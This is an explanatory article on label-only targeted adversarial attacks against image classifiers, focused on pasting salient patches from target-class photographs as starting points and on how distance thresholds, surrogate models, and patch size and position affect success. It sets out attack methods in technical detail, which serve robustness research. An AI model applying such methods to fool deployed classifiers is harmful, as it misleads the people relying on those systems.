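# Pasted image patches as starting points for black-box adversarial attacks, and how visible the result is to people

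## What a label-only attack is and why it needs a starting point

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "tiger cat" or "water bottle". An adversarial example is a picture that somebody has changed slightly so that the classifier returns a wrong label, while a person still recognises the original object. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes a typical case in which VGG-19, a neural network for object recognition, correctly labels a photograph as a tiger cat but labels it as a bus after a small change to the pixel values. Researchers call a procedure that finds such changes an attack, and they run attacks on public models and datasets to test how robust classifiers are.

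In a label-only attack, also called a "hard-label" or "decision-based" attack, the attacker knows nothing about the inside of the classifier. They send in images and read one label for each. Many such attacks start with an image that already gets the wanted wrong label, however different it looks, and move it step by step towards the original picture. Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019), in *Copy and Paste*, proposed making this first image by pasting a small piece of another picture into the original.

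A classifier is a function f from pixel values to labels. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has three values per pixel, or 268,203 in total, and researchers usually scale each value to lie between 0 and 1. Each image x is then a point in a space with one dimension per value. The network computes a score for every class, and f(x) is the class with the highest score. Much of this research uses the ImageNet benchmark, which has 1,000 classes, so f divides the space of images into 1,000 regions. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes.

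### Three kinds of access

An attacker with full access (the "white-box" setting) has the network's weights and can compute a gradient, which is a list with one number per pixel value. Each number gives how fast a score rises or falls as that value changes, so one gradient shows which way to change all 268,203 values. On ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, Brendel and colleagues found that DeepFool, a gradient attack, needed about 7 forward passes (ordinary classifications) and 37 backward passes (gradient computations) per image.

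An attacker with score access cannot compute gradients but can estimate them from the classifier's confidence values. ZOO, an attack described in *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019), does this by raising one pixel value slightly, lowering it slightly, and dividing the difference between the two scores by the size of the step. The full gradient would take two classifications per pixel value, more than 536,000 for a 299 × 299 image, so ZOO works on randomly chosen values instead. In random search, a cruder method described in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the attacker tries a random change and keeps it if the score of the correct class falls. Many attacks track the margin, the gap between the score of the original label and the highest score of any other label. An untargeted attack usually counts as successful when the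 margin drops below zero (*Dashed Line Defense*, 2026). Before then, a fall from 0.93 to 0.92 in the score for "water bottle" is enough to show that a change helped.

Under label-only access, a change that nearly worked returns the same label, "water bottle", as a useless one. Labels give information about direction only at the decision boundary, where a small change can flip them. In *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019) take a point on the boundary, try many small random changes to it, and weight each change +1 if the label flips and −1 if it does not. The weighted average approximates the direction that crosses the boundary most directly. Away from the boundary, small changes all leave the label the same, so the weights are equal and the average gives no useful direction.

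An attacker who sees only labels can still imitate a confidence score. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, do this by adding random noise to an image many times and measuring how robust the wanted label is to the noise. This takes a very large number of classifications. When Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, ran the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, no run succeeded in fewer than 276,000 classifications, and the median was 2.48 million. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, a random walk along the decision boundary, also needs many if it runs until it stops improving. It took 1.2 million forward passes on the ResNet-50 test, where DeepFool took a few dozen.

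A tester with full access to the classifier may still want a label-only attack, because gradients can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Defensive distillation, a training method from 2016, cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It later became clear that the method had only made the gradients vanish. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on distilled networks for handwritten digits and small photographs, it found adversarial changes of about the same order of magnitude as on ordinary networks.

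### Untargeted and targeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one specific wrong label, the target class. Untargeted attacks are nearly meaningless on ImageNet because many of its 1,000 classes are similar. Brunner and colleagues give the example of an Egyptian cat becoming a Persian cat, and Diehl and colleagues leave untargeted attacks out of their evaluation because an attacker could swap one dog breed for another.

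A targeted attack is harder because the attacker must reach one particular region, while an untargeted attacker may land in any of 999. According to Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, the target region is usually also narrower and more isolated. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, measured how often a blind guess reaches it. For each of 5,000 images, they picked a random target class and a random picture from outside that class. They noted whether each pixel value was brighter or darker in the second picture, then shifted all values of the first image by equal amounts in those directions, at 200 different strengths. The label changed to the target class at some strength in 21.5 per cent of cases on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, 3.6 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, and 0.5 per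 cent on ImageNet. The number of classes may not explain the whole drop, since the ImageNet images are also much larger and the network is different, but a targeted attacker on ImageNet cannot rely on a blind guess.

### The formal problem

Let x be the image under attack, which the classifier labels correctly, and let t be the target class. The attacker looks for an image x_adv that solves

minimise ‖x_adv − x‖₂ subject to f(x_adv) = t.

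The double bars with the subscript 2 stand for the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two images' values. Some papers instead use the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single value. The choice matters a lot for pasted patches. A patch of 29 × 29 pixels covers just under 1% of a 299 × 299 image. If it changes every value it covers by 0.5, half of the possible range, the ℓ2 distance is about 25.1. A faint haze that changes every value in the image by 0.05 gives a slightly larger ℓ2 distance, about 25.9, but an ℓ∞ distance ten times smaller.

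Nobody can verify that an attack has found the true minimum distance, so experimenters set a threshold and call the attack successful once the distance falls below it. Brunner and colleagues chose 25.89, the distance of the haze just described, by converting an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 that other papers used. This threshold is a convention, and *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses a different one: √(0.001 × d), where d is the number of dimensions, which comes to about 16.4 for the same image size. An adversarial example at a distance of 20 would therefore count as a success only under Brunner and colleagues' threshold.

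The second limit is on queries, where a query is one input sent to the classifier and one answer received. Attacks are usually measured by how many queries they use. Experimenters set a query budget, which *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defines as the maximum number of queries per input, after which the attack counts as a failure. Brunner and colleagues allowed 15,000, and Yuan and colleagues report results at 500 to 5,000. These budgets are tight, since *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that such attacks often need up to tens of thousands of queries.

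### The two classic starting points

Under this formula, an attack has two natural starting points. One is the image under attack, which is at distance zero but doesn't have the label t that the attacker wants. The other is a target-class image, an ordinary photograph that the classifier already labels t, though it is far from the image under attack.

An attacker who starts from the original image must first find the target region. This is easy in an untargeted attack. The Boundary Attack fills an image with random pixel values and repeats this until the label differs from the original. For a chosen target class, Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard call it "almost impossible" to get the label by adding random noise. Yuan and colleagues' tests support this. They gave RayS, a label-only search that starts from the original image, 5,000 queries per image. It reached the target class within the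 permitted distance for 38.9 per cent of images on CIFAR-10, 3.0 per cent on CIFAR-100 and none of 1,000 on ImageNet. HSJA, an attack that starts from a target-class image, succeeded for 35.5 per cent on the same ImageNet task. The two attacks also search differently, so the starting point may not explain the whole gap.

Starting from an image of the target class removes this difficulty. The attacker can blend it with the image under attack in varying proportions and search for the point where the label changes. Each query halves the remaining range, and Brunner and colleagues usually needed fewer than ten. They also searched the ImageNet validation set for the closest available picture of the target class, so that the attack would start closer to the image under attack.

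Getting close to the target photograph still takes thousands of queries. Swaminathan and Akgün paired 1,000 random ImageNet photographs with photographs of other classes and ran five attacks from one towards the other. On ResNet-50, the median ℓ2 distance after 100 queries was still between 73 and 93, depending on the attack. For their 224 × 224 pixel images, the 0.05 rule gives a threshold of about 19.4. The best median was still above that threshold at 2,500 queries but below it at 5,000. For most of that time, the attacker's picture still contains the target-class image. Brendel and colleagues show a sequence that begins with a Dalmatian and approaches a photograph of a tiger cat, and they judged that the dog had disappeared after about 10,000 queries.

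Most research effort has gone into refinement, the stage that shrinks the distance while keeping the target label. Diehl and colleagues complained in 2019 that hardly anybody had discussed where to start, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues made the same complaint in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026).

### Surrogate models and saliency maps

An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier can use a surrogate model, which is another classifier that does the same kind of task and that the attacker can inspect. Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, so the attacker can compute a change on the surrogate and try it on the classifier under attack. When this works, it works quickly. In Brunner and colleagues' targeted test, a transfer attack from a single ordinary surrogate had succeeded on 7 per cent of images after 500 queries and on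 only 9 per cent after 15,000.

A surrogate can also show which parts of a picture matter. A saliency map assigns each pixel a number, often between 0 and 1, for how strongly it affects the label. Common ways of computing this map need gradients, so a label-only attacker uses a surrogate to compute it. In a photograph of an animal, the high values tend to be in small areas such as the eyes and nose, and Diehl and colleagues cut their patches from those areas.

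In this literature, "salient" can refer to a region of either of two images. Diehl and colleagues show an attack on a photograph of a water bottle with "lion" as the target class. Their salient region is the part of the lion photograph that makes it a lion, which the attacker copies. In other attacks, the salient region is in the image under attack, here the bottle photograph, and consists of the pixels whose change would do most to alter the label. The Jacobian saliency map attack, a full-access method from 2015, uses a map of such pixels to compute its changes. A map of the lion doesn't show where on the bottle photograph a patch would work best, nor does a map of the bottle show what a lion looks like.

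A pasted patch combines the advantages of the two classic starting points. Most of the image is unchanged, so the distance is small, and the classifier already returns the target label. Diehl and colleagues typically found a working patch within ten tries. But the photograph of the water bottle now visibly contains a lion's face, so "lion" is no longer clearly wrong. The formal problem allows this because it requires only the label t and a short distance. The method yields a real adversarial example only if refinement can fade the face until people no longer notice it, while the classifier still returns "lion".

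## Cutting a patch from an image of the target class

Diehl and colleagues assumed that a starting point would be efficient if it was close to the image under attack and differed from it in few dimensions. A closer starting point leaves less distance for refinement to remove. Searching over all 268,203 pixel values is slow, and an attack can ignore every value that already matches the original.

The closest available photograph of the target class does badly on the second criterion, since almost all of its pixels differ from the original. A small patch can do well on both. Suppose a photograph of a lion differs from a photograph of a water bottle by 0.3 on a typical pixel value (as a root mean square). The ℓ2 distance between the two pictures is then about 155. If the attacker copies only 5 per cent of the lion photograph onto the water bottle, the distance falls to about 35, and only 13,410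 values differ from the original. The distance shrinks more slowly than the patch because it is proportional to the square root of the patch's area. To get below the success threshold of 25.89, the patch in this example would have to cover less than 2.8 per cent of the picture, roughly a square of 50 × 50 pixels.

### Why a small region can carry the label

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) measured how much of a picture a network needs to recognise it. They divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into a grid of 49 squares and blurred all but a few. They then searched for the smallest sets of sharp squares that kept at least 90 per cent of the network's confidence in its original label. Across 13 networks, the average set had between 5.5 and 8.8 squares, or 11 to 18 per cent of the picture. Some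 networks needed only two squares, about 4 per cent of the picture, for up to a fifth of the photographs.

The search usually found several such sets in one photograph, on average about 7 to 13 depending on the network. A network may therefore label a photograph "lion" from the eyes and nose alone, or from some other part of the animal alone.

These percentages don't translate directly into patch sizes. In the experiment, a blurred version of the same photograph surrounded the sharp squares. A pasted patch may have to be larger, because the sharp water bottle around it is evidence for another label. But it could also be smaller, because the attacker only needs "lion" to be the top label and doesn't need to reach 90 per cent of the original confidence.

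The networks also differed in how much missing pieces affected them. Jiang and colleagues removed squares from the sufficient sets one at a time and counted the smaller sets that still produced at least half the confidence of the full picture. They found about 297 per photograph on ResNet-50 and 7,268 on Swin-T. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network (CNN), which builds its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Swin-T is a vision transformer, a newer type that divides the picture into squares and computes how strongly each should influence others. A cut that misses part of the lion's face would probably lower confidence more on ResNet-50 than on Swin-T.

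### From a saliency map to a mask

The attacker first collects photographs of the target class. Diehl and colleagues took several per target from the ImageNet validation set. For each photograph, the attacker uses the surrogate to compute a saliency map for the target label. The simplest kind, which Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, include in a comparison of 13 methods, is the absolute value of the gradient:

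M(x_t) = |∂F_t(x_t)/∂x_t|,

where x_t is the target-class image and F_t is the surrogate's score for the target class. Another common method, Grad-CAM, combines the feature maps of a late layer in the network. On many networks these maps have only 7 × 7 cells, so the result is a few coarse blobs that the software stretches to the size of the picture. Diehl and colleagues do not name the method they used.

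The bright points in a gradient map can be scattered, and copying only those pixels would put coloured specks on the water bottle instead of a lion's face. Diehl and colleagues therefore smoothed the map heavily and amplified it. Smoothing averages each value with its neighbours, which merges nearby points but lowers the peaks, and amplifying raises the values again. In the resulting saliency mask m, the contiguous regions of high values are the salient patches.

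The attacker then blends the patch into the image under attack. Diehl and colleagues describe this step in words, but it can be written as

x_start = (1 − m)·x + m·T(x_t),

where T scales and shifts the target-class image, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The mask has to move with the patch, so m here is the mask after the same scaling and shifting. Where m is 0, the water bottle stays as it was. Where m is 1, the lion replaces it, and where m is 0.5, the pixel is the average of the two. The grass around the lion has mask values near 0, so it drops out.

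Subtracting x from both sides gives

x_start − x = m·(T(x_t) − x).

The mask therefore affects both criteria. Each zero removes a dimension from the search, and each value between 0 and 1 reduces the difference in a remaining dimension.

Smoothing also makes the patch less dependent on the surrogate. A saliency map is specific to the network that produced it, and Diehl and colleagues acknowledged that their method could count as a transfer attack, with no guarantee that it works on other networks. If the surrogate relies mainly on the lion's eyes and the classifier under attack relies mainly on its nose, an exact map of the surrogate would leave out the nose, while a broad patch would include both.

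Smoothing makes the patch larger. Extending a square of 50 × 50 pixels by ten pixels on every side makes it 70 × 70, which nearly doubles the area. With the typical difference of 0.3 from the earlier example, the ℓ2 distance rises from about 26 to about 36. Smoothing also adds dimensions to the search, because many pixel values along the soft edges differ slightly from the original.

Diehl and colleagues also considered adversarial patches, which are small synthetic images optimised to dominate a classifier's output, but decided against them because such patches are strikingly visible.

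### Whether the salient region is the right one to cut

In the 2019 test, the method produced a working starting point for all 1,000 images, so the cut was good enough for that pair of networks. But Diehl and colleagues compared it only with whole photographs of the target class. A random piece of the lion photograph, or a plain square around the lion's head, would also have changed fewer pixels than the whole photograph and stayed closer to the original. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the saliency map and how much from pasting something small. Diehl and colleagues wrote that any other segmentation method could replace the map.

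Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) compare regions more directly in *Boosting the Targeted Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, though they study transfer attacks, not starting points. Their attack uses a surrogate to compute a faint change to a picture, at most 16/255 (about 0.06) per pixel value, that is meant to produce the target label on other networks as well. To stop the change from fitting the surrogate too closely, they also optimise it on a second picture, made by enlarging and cropping a region of the first. In one experiment, they took this region from the salient part of the picture, the whole picture, or the non-salient part. The surrogate was DenseNet-121, and the table gives the percentage of attacks that produced the target label on three other networks.

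| Source of the region | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient region | 84.4 | 43.5 | 3.3 |
| Whole image | 62.9 | 20.5 | 0.2 |
| Non-salient region | 42.3 | 18.3 | 0 |

The salient region did best on every network, but this is weak evidence for cutting patches. The regions came from the image under attack, which corresponds to the water bottle, not the lion. All 1,600 attacks behind each figure also used the same randomly chosen picture, so the experiment does not measure how much the result varies between pictures.

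The advantage looks much smaller in another of their tests, which averages over four surrogates. Adding salient regions to the basic attack raised the success rate from 23.8 to 27.3 per cent, while an earlier method that crops from the whole picture reached 26.4 per cent. The two methods differ in other ways too, but this gap of 0.9 percentage points suggests that the gap of more than 20 points on ResNet-50 may not be typical.

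### How far the patch depends on the surrogate

The 2019 test was an easy case for using a surrogate network. Diehl and colleagues computed their saliency maps on Inception-ResNet and attacked Inception-v3, which has a similar design. Both networks were trained on the ImageNet training set, and the target-class images also came from ImageNet. An outside tester may not know the design or the training data of the classifier under attack.

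Inception-v3 can be hard to fool with an attack computed on a less similar surrogate. When Xu and colleagues computed their faint changes on ResNet-50, one version of the attack succeeded on 88.3 per cent of images against VGG-16 but only 13.4 per cent against Inception-v3. A lion's face should transfer better than a faint pattern, since any network that recognises lions has to respond to some part of a lion, but the 2019 experiment includes no success rate for an unrelated surrogate.

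Later studies have tested saliency maps across architectures, including vision transformers, but without pasting anything into another image. Jiang and colleagues used a map made on one network to choose which parts of a photograph to give another. They started from a blurred photograph, restored the most salient pixels first, and averaged the second network's confidence in the correct label as pixels were restored. This "insertion score" is scaled so that 0 is the network's average confidence on fully blurred photographs and 1 is its average confidence on the originals. The table gives the scores for four of their networks. ConvNeXt-T is a newer CNN that borrows design choices from transformers, and DeiT-S is another vision transformer.

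| Network tested | Map from ResNet-50 | Map from ConvNeXt-T | Map from Swin-T | Map from DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Swin-T | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.01 |

Every network did best with its own map. Maps from ResNet-50 also worked fairly well on the three newer networks, while maps from the newer networks worked less well on ResNet-50. Jiang and colleagues concluded that older CNNs use fewer features and that newer networks probably use most of those features too. A tester who doesn't know the target's architecture might therefore do better using an older CNN than a modern one as the surrogate.

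The difference grew when the hidden pixels were set to zero instead of blurred. The map from ResNet-50 then scored 0.67 on Swin-T, but the map from Swin-T scored only 0.47 on ResNet-50. Zeroing the pixels is closer to pasting a patch, because a pasted patch has no blurred lion around it.

Results from a different task look less favourable. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compares maps from networks that predict how authentic people find an image. With MPM, one of the study's mapping methods, the average correlation between maps from different architectures was near zero, except for a pair of VGG networks at 0.35. Maps for some individual images agreed much better.

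A patch can still work when the correlation between the maps is low. One photograph can contain several sets of squares that are each enough to identify the lion, so two networks with different maps can both recognise it from either region. An attacker only needs the classifier under attack to return "lion" for the patch, whatever its map looks like.

The choice of saliency method matters too. Nishankar and colleagues tested their 13 methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact object outlines. For six of the methods, they measured what share of a map's total value fell inside the outline. A random map would score 0.18, and no combination of method and network scored above 0.60. Grad-CAM reached 0.58 on ResNet-50 and 0.56 on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, but only 0.27 on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer that uses linear attention, which needs less computation. A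 patch cut using Grad-CAM on EfficientViT-B2 would often contain background instead of the animal.

Some of the value outside the outline may be legitimate, since a network can use grass as evidence for a lion. The study also found that a method's performance on one network was a poor guide to its performance on another. It ranked the methods on each network by how often the highest point of the map fell within a box around the object, and the average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35. These tests applied each method to the network it was meant to explain, so they can help in choosing a surrogate and a method but don't show whether the resulting patch transfers.

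An attacker could avoid the surrogate by estimating a saliency map from queries to the classifier under attack. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, add random noise z_i to n copies of an image and estimate the gradient as

ĝ = (1/(nσ²)) Σ f_c(x + z_i)·z_i,

where f_c is the score for class c and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Noise that comes with a high score gets more weight, so the sum leans towards changes that raise the score. With 10,000 copies, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient was only 0.114, where 1 would mean the same direction. Adding noise to one small block at a time raised the similarity to as much as 0.385.

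A rough estimate may be enough for a mask. On ViT-B, maps from estimated gradients did slightly better in an insertion test than maps from true gradients (65.6 against 65.2 with the simplest method). These tests used scores. For attackers who see only labels, Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the score with the distance between the returned label and the correct one in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. But far from the decision boundary, small noise doesn't change the label, so the estimate gives no information about which pixels matter. Even where the label does change, querying 10,000 copies would use two-thirds of a 15,000-query budget before the attacker tried any patches.

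## Choosing the size and position of the patch

An attacker can paste a patch at any size and in any position, but can't tell beforehand which placements will get the target label. Diehl and colleagues used trial and error. They cut salient patches from several photographs of the target class, scaled and shifted them at random, and blended them into the image under attack to make 50 candidates. They queried the candidates in order of ℓ2 distance from the original, starting with the closest, and kept the first one that got the target label.

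Ranking the candidates requires no queries, because the attacker has both pictures and can compute the distance between them. If the attacker tries the candidates from closest to farthest, the first success is the closest successful candidate in the set, since every closer one has already failed. An attacker who queried the candidates in random order would have to try all 50 to be sure of finding it.

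Diehl and colleagues usually found a working candidate among the first 10, and testing all 50 uses only a third of one per cent of a 15,000-query budget. If all 50 fail, they suggest adjusting the procedure, making the patches larger, or using a full-sized photograph of the target class. The full photograph is a safe choice, but it is much further from the original image. In one example with "lion" as the target class, its distance was 152.68, compared with 29.51 for the image with a pasted patch.

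### How large a patch can be without refinement

Suppose a square patch is s pixels wide and its values differ from the ones it replaces by d, as a root mean square. The patch covers s² pixels with three colour values each, so the squared differences add up to 3s²d² and the ℓ2 distance is

‖x_start − x‖₂ = d·s·√3.

The success threshold of 25.89 is the distance of a haze that changes every value in a 299 × 299 image by 0.05:

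√(268,203 × 0.05²) = 0.05·√268,203 ≈ 25.89.

Since 268,203 is 3 × 299², the threshold also equals 0.05·299·√3. A patch stays within it if

d·s·√3 ≤ 0.05·299·√3.

Dividing both sides by 299·d·√3 and squaring gives the largest share of the picture that an unrefined patch can cover:

s²/299² ≤ (0.05/d)².

The same rule holds for other image sizes if the threshold still corresponds to a change of 0.05 in every value. The table gives the limit for four values of d. The last column uses the stricter threshold from the work on ray search, √(0.001 × the number of values), which changes the limit to 0.001/d².

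| Difference d | Largest share of the picture | Width in a 299 × 299 image | Largest share, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | about 150 pixels | 10% |
| 0.2 | 6.3% | about 75 pixels | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | about 50 pixels | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 1% | about 30 pixels | 0.4% |

A difference of 0.3 is realistic for two unrelated photographs. The full lion photograph, at a distance of 152.68, differed from its original by about 0.295 per value. At that level, a lion's face 50 pixels wide, a sixth of the picture's width, passes the test if the classifier returns "lion". The same face would exceed the ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 on which the threshold is based.

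A plainly visible patch can therefore count as a success without any refinement. In one example, Diehl and colleagues pasted part of a garter snake into a photograph of a wombat, and the classifier returned "garter snake" on the first query, at a distance of 17.01. That distance alone isn't enough to work out how large the snake was, because an opaque patch at 17.01 covers 1.2 per cent of the picture if d is 0.3, but 10.8 per cent if d is 0.1.

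Two of their other examples, the lion patch (29.51) and a Tibetan mastiff in a photograph of a Ford Model T (36.22), started just outside the threshold. If the lion patch differed from its surroundings as much as the full photograph did, it was equivalent to an opaque patch covering 3.7 per cent of the picture, above the 2.9 per cent limit for that difference.

Real patches can look larger than these figures suggest because they have soft edges. In the blending formula, a pixel with mask value m contributes m² times its squared difference, so a half-transparent pixel counts a quarter as much as an opaque one. For example, an opaque square 40 pixels wide with a half-transparent border of 10 pixels on each side has 1,600 pixels in the square and 2,000 in the border, but the border counts as only 500 opaque pixels. With d at 0.3, the distance is about 23.8, which is within the threshold. An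 opaque patch of the same outer width, 60 pixels, would have a distance of 31.2, which exceeds the threshold.

### Why the closest candidates can fail

Ranking by distance puts small or low-contrast patches first. A faint patch 100 pixels wide with a difference of 0.1 has a distance of 17.3, so it ranks ahead of a distinct patch 40 pixels wide with a difference of 0.5, which has a distance of 34.6. Large, distinct patches should be more likely to succeed against the classifier, so the first patch that succeeds is a compromise between a small distance and a strong effect on the classifier.

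*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a patch can determine the label because of how classifiers are trained. A photograph may contain several things, but only one label counts as correct in training, so the network has to learn to pick out the most salient item. By this reasoning, a lion's face has to be more salient than the water bottle to determine the label, and a small or faint one may not be.

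Diehl and colleagues did not test size or position separately, so the evidence comes from other experiments, most of which used patches optimised to fool a classifier. In *Minority Reports Defense* (2020), a targeted attack with full access to the classifier tried every patch position on small greyscale pictures of clothing. It succeeded on 27 per cent of pictures with a patch of 4 × 4 pixels, 50 per cent with 5 × 5 and 60 per cent with 6 × 6. These patches covered about 2, 3 and 5 per cent of the picture.

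Ordinary pieces of photographs are weaker than optimised patches. Brown and colleagues pasted optimised "toaster" patches of various sizes at random positions in ImageNet pictures, using 400 pictures for each size. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in the same way as a control, did much worse. According to *Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers* (2019), even the optimised patch succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time when it covered 3 per cent of the picture. A low rate is less of a problem for an attacker who can try again. If each candidate had an independent 20 per cent chance, ten candidates would have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one success. Real candidates are not independent, since several may come from the same photograph or be pasted onto the same difficult original.

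In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) tested ordinary pieces on a larger scale. They pasted 100 × 100 pixel pieces at random positions in 256 × 256 pictures and counted how often ResNet-18 returned a chosen label. In a control experiment, they cut the pieces from the centres of target-class photographs and kept the most effective ones. Although the target classes were similar to the original ones, only 10.4 per cent of the pieces succeeded at least half the time. Each piece covered 15 per cent of the picture. With d at 0.3, the altered picture would be at a distance of 52 from the original, more than twice the threshold for that image size.

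Unrelated classes were much harder. Casper and colleagues tried to get pictures of clothing labeled as things like "fire engine" or "traffic light", and only one of 1,000 pieces succeeded at least half the time. Diehl and colleagues chose their target classes at random, so most of their pairs were probably unrelated too, yet they usually succeeded within ten tries.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Casper and colleagues wanted pieces that worked on most pictures of a class, wherever they were pasted. An attacker who needs a starting point has one picture and needs only one placement to work. In the clothing experiment, 54 per cent of the pieces worked on at least one picture, and 87 of the 100 pairs of classes had at least one such piece among their ten. Casper and colleagues also excluded any piece if the network ranked the target class among its ten most likely labels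 for it. An attacker doesn't have this restriction and can use, for example, a lion's face cut from a lion photograph.

The claim that faint patches fail more often is an inference, because these experiments did not vary contrast on its own. A completely transparent patch must fail, since it leaves the picture and its label unchanged, and so must a patch that shrinks to nothing. But success does not necessarily rise steadily as size or contrast increases from zero.

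This also means that a larger set of candidates is not always better. With 5,000 random candidates instead of 50, the first hundred in the ranking might all be specks or nearly transparent patches, and the attacker would use up queries on them before reaching a useful one. Setting a minimum size would avoid this. Diehl and colleagues do not give the range of sizes they used.

### How position changes the distance

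Moving a patch changes its distance because it covers different pixels. If the detail in the patch is unrelated to the detail underneath, the squared difference is approximately

d² ≈ (μ_p − μ_b)² + σ_p² + σ_b².

Here μ_p and μ_b are the average values of the patch and of the background it covers, and σ_p and σ_b are their standard deviations, which measure how much the values vary within each. For simplicity, the formula treats the three colours alike.

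The table shows the effect on a lion's face with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same as that of the textured backgrounds.

| Background under the patch | Difference d | Largest share within the 25.89 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, same average brightness | 0.20 | 6.3% |
| Textured, same average brightness | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Plain, darker by 0.3 | 0.36 | 1.9% |
| Textured, darker by 0.3 | 0.41 | 1.5% |

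In this example, position alone changes the permitted area by a factor of about four. A tawny lion on dry grass would rank ahead of the same lion on a dark blue sky. A plain background also lowers the distance, although people would probably notice a face more easily on a plain wall than among leaves. This is one reason to doubt that the distance reflects how visible the patch is to people.

Variation within the patch adds to the distance from the original image wherever the attacker puts the patch, unless its light and dark areas happen to line up with those underneath. A face with strong shadows therefore starts further away than one photographed in flat light, even on a perfectly matched background.

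These effects follow from the definition of the distance, so an attacker can compute them without querying the classifier. A 50 × 50 pixel patch has 62,500 possible positions in a 299 × 299 image. The 50 random candidates sample only a few of these, and a systematic search could cover far more. But the distance doesn't show whether the classifier will return a label the attacker wants for a given position.

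### Covering the original object

A lion's face pasted on the water bottle adds evidence for "lion" and hides evidence for "water bottle", while the same face on the wall behind leaves the bottle uncovered. A patch should therefore work better on the object, but the ranking does not account for this and may place the wall higher.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) measured the effect with optimised patches on 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet pictures. They compared random positions with the position where the patch covered the most object pixels, which they found using a segmentation network, a network that marks the pixels belonging to objects. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified pictures whose label changed after they added a patch optimised towards the label "plate".

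| Network | 50 × 50 patch, random | 50 × 50 patch, on the object | 25 × 25 patch, random | 25 × 25 patch, on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39 | 46 | 19 | 21 |
| ResNet-18 | 57 | 63 | 22 | 29 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48 | 55 | 35 | 37 |

Covering the object with the patch raised the success rate in every case, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points. Halving the patch's width lowered the rate by 13 to 35 points. Any wrong label counted as a success in this test, so some of the gain from covering the object may have come from hiding it, which would not by itself produce the target label.

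For targeted attacks, the advantage of careful placement may be even smaller. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) tests patches on the regions that most influence the classifier, where they might hide evidence for the original class and add evidence for the target. Random positions did nearly as well as the best one, while success depended strongly on the target label. These patches were again optimised. A piece of an ordinary photograph is weaker, so it might benefit more from covering the object.

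Most pictures have at least one good position for the patch, although the object's location is a poor guide to it. Kimhi and colleagues also pasted their patches at every second pixel across each picture. On ResNet-50, the 50 × 50 "plate" patch changed the label in at least one position for 84 per cent of pictures, compared with 46 per cent for the position on the object. Most of the positions with the strongest effect were on the object, but many other positions on the object had a weaker effect. In the experiments with small greyscale pictures in *Minority Reports Defense*, 6 × 6 patches that could succeed somewhere did so in an average of 41 of the 529 available positions, or about 8 per cent.

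Very small shifts cause part of the variation. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, shrank photographs to about 100 pixels, placed them at random on a black 224 × 224-pixel background, then moved them by one pixel. The top label changed in 11 to 29 per cent of cases on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. These networks repeatedly discard values at regular intervals, so a feature that lands on a retained position before the shift may fall between two retained positions afterwards.

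Object detectors, which locate and name objects in an image, can be unstable in the same way. *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room at various positions and ran a detector on each version. The detector sometimes missed the elephant and in one position labelled it a chair. Its labels for other objects could also change, even when the elephant did not overlap them.

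This instability helps explain why random placement works. A patch that fails in one position may succeed a few pixels away, so each new position gives the attacker another chance. The attacker doesn't need the label to stay the same if the patch moves again, because the patch stays in place during refinement.

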